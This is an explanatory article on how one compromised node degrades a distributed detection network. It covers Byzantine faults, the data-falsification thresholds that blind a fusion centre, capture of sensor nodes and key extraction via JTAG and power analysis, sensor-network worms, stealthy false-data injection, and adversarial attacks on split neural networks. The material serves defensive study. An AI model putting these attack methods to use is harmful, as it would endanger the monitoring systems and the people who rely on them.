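# How an attack on one compromised node spreads through a distributed detection network

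## What a distributed detection network is

A distributed detection network is a set of sensors, devices or programs that jointly decide whether something is present, or which of several classes it belongs to. The textbook example is a field of sensors used to detect an intruder. Each sensor measures a noisy signal, such as sound or a radar return, and the network combines the measurements into one decision. Chamberland and Veeravalli point out in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* that this decision may be the network's only task in surveillance. Other systems must first establish that an object is present before they can estimate its position or speed.

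Engineers state the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Under H₀ the signal is absent and the sensors measure only noise, and under H₁ the signal is present. The detection probability is the chance of deciding that the signal is present when H₁ is true, and the false-alarm probability is the chance of making the same decision when H₀ is true. A miss is a failure to detect a signal that is present, so its probability is one minus the detection probability. These probabilities are defined both for a single sensor and for the whole network. A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms, so a designer has to choose a trade-off. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the two usual ways to do this. The designer can cap the false-alarm probability and then minimise misses, or assign losses to the errors and prior probabilities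 to the hypotheses and then minimise the expected loss.

The sensors usually send much less than they measure, although they could send all of it to one computer. In the model that Tsitsiklis sets out in *Decentralized Detection*, sensor i applies a rule γᵢ to its observation yᵢ and sends the result, a message uᵢ drawn from a short list of D possible messages. A fusion centre, the unit that collects the messages, applies its own rule γ₀ to them and issues the network's decision. With D = 2, each message is a single bit, 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and most authors call that bit the sensor's local decision. Tsitsiklis warns that this name can mislead, because the messages that minimise the centre's error may be very poor guesses when read individually.

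The centre computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the received reports under H₁ divided by their probability under H₀. If the sensors' errors are independent given the true hypothesis, each report multiplies this ratio by its own factor. With five sensors that each have a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm probability of 0.2, every 1 multiplies the ratio by four and every 0 divides it by four. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is therefore a majority vote. The vote detects the signal 94.2% of the time and raises a false alarm 5.8% of the time, compared with 80% and 20% for a single sensor. This gain depends on the errors being independent, which they are not when one attacker controls several nodes.

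### How the nodes connect

"Node" is the general word for a member of the network: a sensor, device, vehicle or software agent that observes, computes or relays. The simplest layout is the star, in which every node reports straight to the fusion centre and nodes do not talk to each other. (Signal-processing papers call it the parallel configuration.)

In a tree, the fusion centre sits at the root and most nodes reach it only through other nodes, which relay or condense what they receive. A chain, where each sensor combines its own observation with the decision of the sensor before it, is a tree with a single branch. Viswanathan and Varshney criticise the chain because delays accumulate and one broken link in the middle degrades the result considerably. As the number of sensors grows, the miss probability also falls much more slowly in a chain than in a star.

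In the next layout, the nodes are peers with no centre. Chen, Kar and Moura (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, explain it with air-quality sensors spread over a city. Each sensor keeps an estimate of pollution, exchanges it with its neighbours, and then replaces it with a weighted average of its old value, the neighbours' values and its own latest measurement. Repeating this averaging until all nodes agree is called consensus.

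A newer layout splits one classifier over several machines. A neural network computes in layers, so the device with the camera can run the early layers and send their outputs, called intermediate features, to a server that runs the rest. *Distributed Deep Neural Networks over the Cloud, the Edge and End Devices* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) applies this design to six cameras that view the same area from different places. Each camera's device first sends a score for each class (car, bus or person) to a local aggregator. If the combined scores are clear enough, meaning their entropy is below a threshold, the aggregator makes the classification. Otherwise the devices send their intermediate features to the cloud, where further layers complete it.

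Researchers use "distributed" and "decentralized" inconsistently. In *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) call a system with a central server "distributed" and one without a server "decentralized". Chen and colleagues use the two words nearly the other way round. Yang and colleagues concede that no convention exists within or between disciplines, so it is safer to check what each node sends and where than to rely on the label.

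### Why designers divide the work

Sensors' ranges often overlap only in part, so a signal may reach some sensors and not others. Viswanathan and Varshney argue that processing then has to start at the sensors. They also list lower bandwidth, lower cost and higher reliability as reasons to process signals there. This loses some accuracy because the centre receives only summaries, but good processing at the sensors can keep the loss small.

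On its own, the worst-placed of the six cameras classified under 40% of the test objects correctly, and the best just over 70%. Together they reached 97%, and the local aggregator classified about 61% of the objects without the cloud. At that setting, a device sent 62 bytes per object on average. The most it sent at any setting was 140 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the raw image. When Teerapittayanon and colleagues removed any single device, accuracy stayed above 95%. The test set held only 171 samples, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the gap between one camera and six is far too wide to be noise.

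How well the system tolerates failures, however, depends on where the neural network is split. Six cameras that each hold a full set of early layers can stand in for one another. If a designer instead places the segments of one network in sequence across several devices, every device becomes necessary. *Pervasive AI for IoT applications* (2021), a survey of such systems, notes that this raises the risk of a node failure, which may worsen the result or prevent it from arriving. Connections that skip a layer help somewhat, because a later device can still receive an earlier one's output when the device between them fails.

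### Compromised nodes and Byzantine nodes

A compromised node is one whose behaviour an attacker controls while the other nodes still accept it as a member. Chen and colleagues separate preventive security, such as authentication, from reactive measures that keep the system working after prevention has failed. Authentication stops an unregistered device from feeding data to the fusion centre, but it doesn't stop a hijacked sensor that is already registered, because that sensor still holds valid credentials.

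A Byzantine node is a compromised or faulty node that may send anything, including different messages to different receivers. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes several divisions of an army camped around a city, whose generals must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish", and the loyal generals need a procedure that still brings them to the same plan.

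Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who invented the order, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, and since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to show that an army needs at least 3m + 1 generals to cope with m traitors. Requiring only rough agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, does not lower this bound. Unforgeable signatures lower it because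 they prevent Lieutenant 2 from inventing an order.

The mathematics is slightly older than the name. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that one such fault defeats a three-processor system, contrary to the general assumption at the time. In his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport says that he and his coauthors wrote that later paper mainly to introduce the name, and that the generals were originally Albanian.

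The Byzantine generals problem began in reliability engineering, where one example is a radar site in a missile defence system that malfunctions and gives different readings to different processors. This can happen without intent, so "Byzantine" covers faults as well as attacks. Definitions vary, however. Yang and colleagues contrast Byzantine faults with crash faults, in which a node works correctly until it stops and then stays silent. Chen and colleagues define a Byzantine device as one that tries to disrupt the task by sending falsified data, which excludes accidental malfunctions. In a star network, each node has only one receiver, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different receivers as the treacherous commander does.

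The five-sensor majority vote illustrates how much worse an attack is than a breakdown. The table's values come from the binomial formula, with four sensors working normally and both hypotheses equally likely.

| Behaviour of the fifth sensor | Detection | False alarm | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Broken, always sends 0 | 81.9% | 2.7% | 10.4% |
| Compromised, sends the reverse of its own verdict | 85.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
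| Compromised, sends the reverse of the truth | 81.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |

The sensor stuck at 0 reduces detections but also suppresses false alarms, while the attacker's sensor reduces detections and adds false alarms. The last row requires the attacker to know whether an intruder is present, which is plausible if the attacker is also the one sending the intruder.

We can therefore learn little about attacks from a test with random failures. In the six-camera system, for example, the local aggregator takes the highest score that any device has sent for each class. If a device goes silent, the network loses only that device's view. But if a device sends a high enough score for "bus", that becomes the network's score for "bus", whatever the other five report. Teerapittayanon and colleagues simulated missing devices but no hostile ones.

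Lamport and colleagues make a related distinction for signatures. A processor that malfunctions at random will produce another processor's valid signature only by chance, and a simple arithmetic scheme can make that chance as small as the designer wants. If someone who wants to disrupt the system is operating the processor, the designer needs cryptography.

It can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies a classifier split between a device and a server, where an attacker replaces the intermediate features to force a wrong class. A detector trained on normal features wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless features over a clean connection and 30.1% when there were bursts of interference on the link. Such noise barely affects the classifier (noise labelled severe in the paper lowered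 its accuracy by about half a percentage point), so an operator would see repeated alarms from a system that works well. The paper's own detector, which accounts for how the noise behaves, does better, but its performance also falls close to chance when the noise is strong enough.

### What "spread" can mean

An attack "spreading" through a network can mean different things. In the mildest sense, a false report alters the joint decision. In the table above, the other four sensors keep measuring and reporting as before, and only the vote is wrong. Papers on the star often assume this limit. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013), for example, assumes that compromised nodes cannot alter what honest nodes transmit. This assumption can fail in a tree, where a relay can alter the honest nodes' reports as it forwards them.

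When nodes exchange values as peers, a false value from one node alters the states of others. An air-quality sensor that averages in a neighbour's false reading then holds a wrong estimate, which it passes on at the next exchange. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, Kallas (2025) simulates a case where falsified measurements lead a whole network of averaging nodes to settle on H₁ although H₀ is true. The attacker did not compromise most of those nodes, which run the correct program on contaminated input.

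Finally, the compromise itself can spread, giving the attacker power over nodes beyond the first. A worm, for example, copies itself from device to device. A weaker form of spread needs no copying. Manufacturers tend to install the same trained model on every device, and *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) points out that an attacker who opens one device knows the model and defences of all the rest. The attacker can then compute, rather than guess, small changes to an input that make the model misclassify it. This gives the attacker knowledge of the other devices but not control over them, so the attacker still has to present an altered input to each one.

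The damage from any of these has a size, a reach and a duration. Size is the rise in the network's error probability, such as the step from 5.8% to 18.1% in the table. Reach is the number of honest nodes that end up with a wrong value or a wrong decision. Reach need not increase with size, since a small bias may spread to every peer in the network, while a disastrous vote at a fusion centre changes no other sensor. Duration is how long the harm persists after someone has repaired or removed the node. A fusion centre that decides each case afresh recovers as soon as it stops counting the bad reports. Peers have already averaged the false value into their own states, so they need fresh measurements to correct them. An attacker who has copied the model from one device can still use it after the owner recovers that device, until the other devices run something else.

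## Why such a network can be attacked at many points

An attacker can change the decision of a distributed detection network without reaching the fusion centre. Every report begins as light, sound or a radio return, and several machines handle it before the decision. Altering the signal or the report at any point changes what every later machine receives.

### From the scene to the decision

The first of these places is the scene the sensors observe. An intruder can play a recording near a microphone or wear a printed pattern in front of a camera. Every device still works correctly, and the sensor sends an accurate, properly signed report of a misleading measurement. The attacker's gain is limited because a decoy affects only the sensors close enough to pick it up.

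An attacker who controls a device can do more, because the device's reports no longer depend on the scene. The attacker can also copy the device's cryptographic keys and use them to send reports in the node's name from another machine. If the device holds a trained model, the attacker can study it to find inputs that fool it, or change its parameters so that it misclassifies ordinary scenes.

An attacker may be able to attack the link between devices without compromising any of them. *Steel, Cast Iron and Concrete* (Stajano, 2008) describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge attacked wireless sensor networks by jamming them, replaying old messages, injecting malformed packets and faking acknowledgements. They tested MICAz nodes, a common commercial type, to learn how secure a system for monitoring bridges, tunnels or water pipes would be. Jamming silences a node, and a fake acknowledgement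 stops it from resending a lost report. If messages carry no time or counter, an attacker can hide an intruder by replaying an old "absent" report. If they also carry no proof of origin, the attacker can write new ones.

Signatures stop a compromised relay from rewriting a report that it only forwards, but the relay can still delay or drop the report. A relay that adds up or averages reports must be able to read them, and if it is compromised, it can falsify the result.

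An attacker who controls the fusion centre chooses the decision directly. The Cambridge researchers judge that the most damaging attacks may be those that start from a weakness in one part of the system, such as the radio network, and end with control of the gateway or central computer. Designers nevertheless often assume that the fusion centre is well protected.

Even a fusion centre that works correctly can miss false data, if the attacker knows how it checks the reports. Chen and colleagues describe such a check for a power grid, where a central computer receives the meter readings

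y = Hθ + w + a.

Here θ is the true state of the grid, the matrix H describes what each meter measures, w is noise and a is what the attacker adds. The computer finds the state θ̂ that best fits the readings y and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, ‖y − Hθ̂‖, exceeds a threshold. If the attacker chooses a = Hc for some vector c, the readings look exactly as they would if the true state were θ + c, so the mismatch doesn't grow. For example, if three meters measure the same voltage, an attacker who adds five volts to only one reading makes the meters disagree, but adding five volts to all three doesn't. Noise aside, the check catches attacks on up to s meters if the computer could still work out the state after losing any s of them, so with the three voltmeters it catches attacks on up to two.

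Finally, the nodes receive software and trained models through an update channel. If they accept a malicious update as genuine, the attacker gains control of every node that installs it, without needing physical access to any of them. In networks that train a model jointly, a compromised node can also send a poisoned model update to the rest.

### The odds of at least one compromised node

Suppose a network has 100 nodes and an attacker compromises each one independently with probability 1%. The chance that no node is compromised is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one compromised node is about 63%. With 10 nodes it is about 10%, and with 500 it is above 99%. The designer of the 100-node network would have to cut the risk for each node from 1% to about 0.05% to bring the chance of at least one compromise down to 5%.

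Chen and colleagues doubt that prevention can go that far in a decentralised network. The devices are in many different places and lack the computing power for some of the protections that a data centre can run.

If nodes share software or keys, their risks are not independent. Suppose all 100 nodes run the same program, and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that works on every node. Each node's risk is still 1%, and the expected number of compromised nodes is still one. The chance of at least one compromised node falls from 63% to 1%, but the chance of losing all 100 rises from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1%. With independent risks, even five or more compromised nodes would occur only about 0.3% of the time. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the chance that at least one node is compromised and hugely underestimate the chance of losing most of the network at once.

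### Capturing a sensor node

In *Node Compromise in Sensor Networks*, Hartung, Balasalle and Han (2005) copied the program memory and stored data from a Mica2, then the most widely used sensor node, in under a minute. The node has an 8-bit processor, 128 KB of program memory and 4 KB of working memory. Transferring and converting the data took about 45 seconds, and typing commands took about 15. They used a computer, a serial cable, a programming board and a free program. The cable costs a few dollars and the board tens to hundreds of dollars.

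Hartung and colleagues also copied a node's working memory within seconds through JTAG, a standard interface for testing and debugging processors. Engineers had generally considered this memory the safest place for keys because it loses its contents when the power goes off. The researchers then installed TinySec, an encryption scheme for sensor nodes, and found its key in the copied memory. The key was at the same address in each program they tried, so an attacker who knows the address can read the key without copying the rest of the memory. Their times exclude finding the node and analyzing its program, which could take far longer.

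TinySec gave the whole network one key. A single capture therefore let the attacker read all the traffic and forge reports from any node.

Stronger encryption or signatures would not have helped against the captured node, because it still held valid keys. A signature proves only that the sender has the key, not that the measurement is true.

Before Becher, Benenson and Dornseif (2006) published *Tampering with Motes*, protocol designers had mostly assumed that nodes could be captured without asking how much work it took. The paper set out to measure that effort for several physical attacks. The researchers gained access to the external memory, the bootstrap loader (the small program that installs software on the node) and the JTAG interface, and they recommended disabling the programming interfaces. They also noted that a captured node disappears from the network for a substantial time. If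 its neighbours detect its absence, they can treat the node as suspect when it returns.

This defence works only if the attacker has to interrupt the node. In *Stealthy Compromise of Wireless Sensor Nodes with Power Analysis Attacks*, de Meulenaer and Standaert recovered keys from two common types of node while the nodes kept running. A processor's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles. The attacker takes one byte of the key, predicts the consumption for each of its 256 possible values, and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the recorded consumption. The attacker then repeats this for the other bytes.

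De Meulenaer and Standaert recovered nodes' encryption keys by measuring their power consumption with a laboratory oscilloscope. They put a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply and removed several filtering components, feeding the node through a temporary line so that it never lost power and its messages continued normally. About 40 recordings were enough for the MICAz and 80 for the TelosB. Collecting them takes about 13 hours if a TelosB sends one encrypted packet every ten minutes, but only minutes if a MICAz sends one every second. The encryption software had no protection against the method, and they assumed that nobody would notice a person working beside the node for hours. That is plausible in a remote field but much less so in a guarded building.

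Some nodes take less effort to attack. In *Locally Exploiting Wireless Sensors*, Goodspeed used a few syringe probes to read an encryption key as it travelled unencrypted between two chips on the circuit board. Goodspeed (2009) also found that many devices leave the factory with the fuses that should be blown to block JTAG access still intact. In *Reverse engineering WirelessHart hardware*, Lorente attacked factory automation nodes at low cost and found the same weakness. Their microcontrollers could protect the memory from being read, but this protection was off by default.

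### Code that travels by radio

An attacker must visit each node to capture it physically, which limits how many they can capture, but a flaw they can exploit by radio removes that limit.

Hartung and colleagues thought the Mica2 was fairly safe from standard buffer overflow attacks. In these attacks, the attacker sends a message longer than the space set aside for it, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory with instructions that the processor then runs. The Mica2 keeps instructions and data in separate memories, a design called the Harvard architecture. Radio messages go into the data memory, and the processor doesn't run instructions from there. The added security was a side effect of a layout that the designers chose for speed.

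According to De Meulenaer and Standaert, Gu and Noorani used specially built packets to make a node briefly execute outside code, and Francillon and Castelluccia (2008) extended this to inject arbitrary code permanently. The later attack strings together fragments of the program already on the node to copy the attacker's code into program memory, without needing to run instructions from data memory. The injected code can then send the same packets to the node's neighbours, which makes it a worm.

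A worm needs a path of vulnerable nodes to spread, and nodes that all run the same software provide one. On a ten-by-ten grid where each node can reach its four nearest neighbours, a worm that starts in one corner needs at most 18 hops to reach all 100 nodes. Nodes that run a different program, or a corrected version, stop the worm unless another path leads around them. Separate keys are a weaker obstacle, because an infected node has valid keys for talking to its neighbours, so its malicious packets pass authentication.

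### Neural networks split between devices

When a neural network runs partly on a device and partly on a server, an attacker can target the intermediate features sent between them. It isn't obvious whether these features are easier to attack than the original image.

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, using 1,000 images that the networks had classified correctly. They let the attacker change the image or the features by only a small amount, ε, and counted how often the networks then misclassified the image. The table gives their results for an attacker who knows the model and uses its gradients to choose the change. Both networks have five blocks of layers, and the device does more of the computation when the cut is later.

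| Network | Change allowed (ε) | Image | Features after block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

With the smallest change, every step deeper into the network makes the attack much harder. With a change five times larger, a cut after the first or third block offers almost no protection, and only the last cut still helps. That cut also requires the most computation on the device, which has to run nearly all the layers itself. An attacker who saw only the network's output scores did worse, succeeding about 20% of the time on features after the third block in both networks, even with the larger change.

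Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. Let Y be the true class, X the image and T the features. The mutual information I(Y;T) measures how much the features reveal about the class. Since the device computes T from X alone, processing can only lose information, and the loss is

I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T).

Now compare an altered image X′, which produces features T′, with features T″ that the attacker alters directly. If both attacks cause the same loss,

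I(X′;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T″).

The altered image can't contain more information about the class than the original, so I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and therefore I(Y;T′) ≤ I(Y;T″). The directly altered features, T″, thus keep at least as much information about the class as the features computed from the altered image, T′. The same argument applies to an early layer and a later one.

The proof is simple, but it compares attacks that lose equal amounts of information, whereas the experiments compare attacks that change the numbers by equal amounts. Equal changes needn't lose equal information. An attacker also has less reason to keep changes small in intermediate features, which nobody looks at, than in an image, where people might notice them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that feature values have no natural upper or lower limit and treat small changes as a starting point for research.

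The attack that Yousefi and Debroy study drops this restriction, and they report the opposite effect of depth. Their attacker intercepts features without knowing the model and trains a generator on them, a network that compresses a feature to a short code and rebuilds it. To attack, the attacker mixes the code of the current feature with another code,

z = (1 − ν)z₀ + νz₁,

and sends the server a feature rebuilt from the mixture. The strength ν runs from 0 to 1. Yousefi and Debroy found that later cuts generally made this attack more effective on VGG19 and AlexNet, and that the server's wrong answers came with higher confidence. They attribute this to later features carrying more of the image's meaning, which helps the generator produce convincing substitutes.

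The two results are compatible, though the studies also differ in their models and images. A late cut protects against small changes to a genuine feature, but much less against replacing the feature altogether. An attacker who controls the link can do either.

A server can try to detect the replacements. Yousefi and Debroy's detector uses its own compress-and-rebuild network, trained only on normal features, to measure how badly each arriving feature fits. It also computes the median error and the typical spread around it, to avoid mistaking interference for an attack. Bursts of interference severely damage a few numbers and leave the rest unchanged, so they hardly change the median.

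They score the detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked feature as more suspicious than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Against a strong attack on VGG19 under severe noise, it scored at least 0.99 for cuts at layers 12, 16 and 18, but 0.56 at layer 20. Under moderate noise, it scored 0.82 to 0.86 at layer 20, depending on the attack's strength. Each check took 6.5 to 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics processor, which is fast enough for many uses.

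So the detector works worst on VGG19 at the deepest cut, where a replacement is most convincing. MobileNet doesn't follow this pattern. Under extreme noise, its score was 0.94 at layer 40 but only 0.62 at layer 20, so an operator would have to test the particular model and cut. The tests assume an attack-free training period and an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could train the generator to produce features that pass it, so a determined opponent would probably lower these scores.

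An attacker who controls one device in the chain doesn't need a generator or gradients. In *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020) put different layers of two image classifiers on different Raspberry Pi computers. Their attacker sees one layer's parameters, input and output, but not the original image or the final classification.

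Replacing a layer's parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance cut the accuracy to 16% or less, whichever layer they chose. This would also escape a defender who monitors only those two statistics. Reversing the sign of every parameter in the last layer reduced accuracy to zero in both networks. Milder changes did little. After the attacker multiplied the parameters of AlexNet's first layer by 0.6, accuracy was still 85%, and the same change in the last layer had almost no effect. (Several AlexNet entries stand at 100%, well above what that network normally achieves on ImageNet, so the percentages are probably relative to its undisturbed performance or come from an easier set of images.)

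A classifier that suddenly gets everything wrong attracts attention. The attacker can avoid this by switching on the altered parameters only occasionally, as Mohammed and colleagues propose. Each bad result then looks much like an ordinary mistake to the other devices.

### Separate keys and checks on the software

Replacing a single network-wide key with many keys limits what an attacker gains by capturing one node. If 100 nodes have six neighbours each, the network has 300 links. Capturing one node exposes all 300 if they share a key, but only six, or 2%, if each link has its own. *LEAP*, by Zhu, Setia and Jajodia, presents a key scheme based on this principle. The scheme aims to confine the effect of a capture to the node's immediate neighbourhood while still allowing nodes to process each other's data.

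In LEAP, the nodes agree on these keys after deployment by starting with a common master key, using it to set up the others, and then erasing it. This is safe only if setup finishes before an attacker can capture a node and read its memory. Hartung and colleagues object that capture takes seconds, while setup could take tens of minutes if an aircraft scatters the nodes and they land at different times. Deng, Hartung and colleagues warn in *A Practical Study of Transitory Master Key Establishment For Wireless Sensor Networks* that an attacker who obtains the master key can expose every key in the network. Using separate keys then provides no protection. Even when the separate keys stay secret, a captured node can still send false reports of its own.

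Attestation checks whether a node still runs the right software. Shaneck (2005) wanted to do this by radio, because people may not know exactly where a sensor dropped from an aircraft has landed. In a typical software-based scheme, a verifier sends a random number, and the node uses it to compute a checksum over its memory. Altered memory gives a different checksum. A compromised node could compute the correct checksum from a clean copy of the program, but this takes extra time, so the verifier also sets a deadline.

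The deadline works only if the verifier knows how fast the node is and how long the radio link takes. Even then, an attacker may meet the deadline by passing the challenge to a faster computer. Hartung and colleagues also point out that someone who can erase and reprogram a node can leave all the required keys in place, so the new software has everything it needs to pose as the old.

Shaneck's method checks the fixed contents of a node's memory: its programs, keys and settings. It should therefore catch a worm that has permanently rewritten the node's program. It won't catch an attacker who learned the key by power analysis and then restored the circuit board, or one who put a decoy in front of the sensor. Neither attack changes the fixed contents of memory, so the node passes the test.

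## False reports to a fusion centre, 2006 to 2014

A majority vote withstands one false report fairly well. Suppose 11 sensors report to a fusion centre, and each independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, whether or not an intruder is present. The vote is wrong when at least six sensors are wrong, which happens 1.2% of the time. If one sensor always reports the opposite of the truth, the vote is wrong when at least five of the other ten are wrong, which happens 3.3% of the time.

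The false report decides the outcome only when the ten honest sensors split five to five, which happens 2.6% of the time. Part of the damage comes from losing a working sensor. If the centre ignored the compromised sensor and tossed a coin to break ties, its error rate would still be 2.0%.

Data falsification means sending reports that differ from what a node observed or received. The table shows the majority vote's error as more of the 11 sensors falsify their reports. The middle column assumes that the attacker knows whether an intruder is present. In the last column, compromised sensors reverse their own verdicts, so their reports are right whenever the original verdicts were wrong.

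| Compromised sensors out of 11 | Report the opposite of the truth | Reverse their own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 20.3% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 42.3% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 40.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 59.6% |

The fusion centre's error rate grows much faster than the number of compromised sensors. If the error rate passed 50%, a centre that knew about the attack could do better by reversing the vote, so the attacker gains most by making the vote no better than chance.

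### Rules that one node can override

Under an "any alarm counts" rule, the fusion centre raises the alarm if any sensor sends a 1. This rule needs sensors that seldom send a false 1. If each sensor sends one 0.1% of the time, a network of 11 raises a false alarm 1.1% of the time. One compromised node that always sends 1 increases that rate to 100%. It can't hide an intruder, though, because any honest sensor can still trigger the alarm.

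Under an "all must agree" rule, one node that always sends 0 hides every intruder, but no node can cause a false alarm by itself. If the number of 1s required is between two and ten, no single node can force either outcome.

If the centre averages raw readings, one compromised node can cause a false alarm or hide an intruder. Suppose honest sensors read about 0 without an intruder and about 1 with one, and the centre raises the alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. With ten honest sensors, the compromised node can cause a false alarm by sending 6 when they read 0, or hide an intruder by sending −5 when they read 1. If the centre first clips every reading to the range from 0 to 1, the node can shift the average by at most 1/11. The same limit applies to one-bit reports, since each can only be 0 or 1.

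### Attackers who know the truth

In *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009), Marano, Matta and Tong worked out the most harm that false reports can do in a large network. In their model, each sensor sends one of M symbols. According to the summary in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013), the compromised nodes know which hypothesis is true and draw their symbols from whatever distribution does the most damage.

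The measure of damage is the error exponent. If the designer caps the false-alarm probability, the miss probability of a network with N sensors falls roughly as e^(−ND), and D is the exponent. By a theorem known as Stein's lemma, D equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different a report's distributions are under the two hypotheses:

D(p₀‖p₁) = Σᵤ p₀(u) ln[p₀(u)/p₁(u)].

Here p₀(u) and p₁(u) are the probabilities that a sensor sends u under H₀ and H₁. For one-bit reports with a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm probability of 0.2, D is about 0.83, so each additional sensor cuts the miss probability by a little more than half.

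Now let an attacker control a fraction α of the nodes, without the centre knowing which. Every report then comes from a mixture of honest and false ones, and the exponent becomes

D((1−α)p₀ + αa₀ ‖ (1−α)p₁ + αa₁),

where a₀ and a₁ are the distributions that the compromised nodes use under H₀ and H₁. *On the Performance Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) uses the same expression for attackers who can alter their readings only by a limited amount. Without that limit, and with one-bit reports, the attacker minimises the divergence by always sending 1 when the signal is absent and 0 when it is present.

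With 10% of the nodes compromised, this attack halves the exponent to 0.42. The network then needs about twice as many sensors to reach the same very small miss probability, compared with about five times as many with 20% of nodes compromised and 29 times as many with 30%.

At some fraction the exponent reaches zero, and no number of sensors is enough. This is blinding: the reports the centre receives are equally likely whether or not the signal is present, so they carry no information. For the sensors above, a 1 must be as likely under H₀ as under H₁:

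0.2(1−α) + α = 0.8(1−α).

This gives α = 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. At that fraction, half the reports the centre receives are 1s, on average, under either hypothesis. In the table of 11 sensors, 37.5% lies between four and five compromised sensors, where the error in the middle column passes 50%.

The general formula follows from the same balance. Let V = ½ Σᵤ |p₁(u) − p₀(u)|, which for one bit is the detection probability minus the false-alarm probability. The honest nodes create a difference of (1−α)V between the two hypotheses. The compromised nodes can cancel a difference of at most α. Setting the two equal gives

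α = V/(1+V).

With V = 0.6, this is again 0.6/1.6. Less accurate sensors are easier to blind. If the detection and false-alarm probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, V is 0.2 and the attacker needs only one node in six.

The blinding fraction rises if each sensor sends several observations of the same situation before the centre decides. Five one-bit observations raise V from 0.6 to 0.88 and the blinding fraction to 46.9%. As the number of observations grows, V approaches 1 and the fraction approaches one half for any sensor that is better than chance. A long honest record leaves little doubt about the true hypothesis. To cancel each one, the attacker needs an equally long forged record that supports the other hypothesis, and so needs as many compromised nodes as honest ones. The centre then receives contradictory records from two groups of equal size and cannot tell which group is honest.

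*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* notes that attackers in practice don't know the true hypothesis, but accepts the result as a bound. The model may be more realistic than this objection suggests, because compromised nodes can pool their observations before they lie. Five of the sensors above, voting among themselves, would identify the true hypothesis 94.2% of the time. In a network of 1,000, the 375 nodes needed for blinding would almost never be wrong. The assumption is much less realistic for a single compromised node, or for several that can't communicate in time.

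### Attackers who see only what their sensors see

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, studied compromised nodes that act separately on their own verdicts. Such a node changes a 0 to a 1 with probability P₁₀, and a 1 to a 0 with probability P₀₁. Let P_d and P_f be each sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities. The probability that the centre receives a 1 from a given node then differs between the two hypotheses by

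(P_d − P_f)[1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)].

The centre is blind when this difference is zero, which requires α = 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁). Neither probability can exceed 1, so the attacker must control at least half the nodes. The condition does not depend on the sensors' accuracy because a compromised node bases its false reports on its own sensor's measurements, so poor sensors weaken the honest and false reports equally.

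An attacker with more than half the nodes must leave some verdicts unreversed to blind the centre. If 80% of the nodes reversed every verdict, a centre that knew this would reverse the reports back. To blind it, the reversal probabilities P₁₀ and P₀₁ must add up to 1.25, for example 0.625 each.

A blind centre can still use its prior knowledge of how often the signal is present. In an example with 11 nodes and a signal that is present 60% of the time, *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* finds that a blind centre's error is 40%, because it can do no better than always answer "present". The average error can be misleadingly low when the signal is rare. If an intruder is present 1% of the time, a blind centre that always answers "absent" is wrong only 1% of the time but misses every intruder.

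### One compromised node among many

Both thresholds are fractions of the network, so a single compromised node can't blind a large one. In a network of 1,000 of the sensors above, the attacker would need 375 nodes if it knew the truth and 500 if it didn't. In a network of two, one compromised node is enough to reach either threshold.

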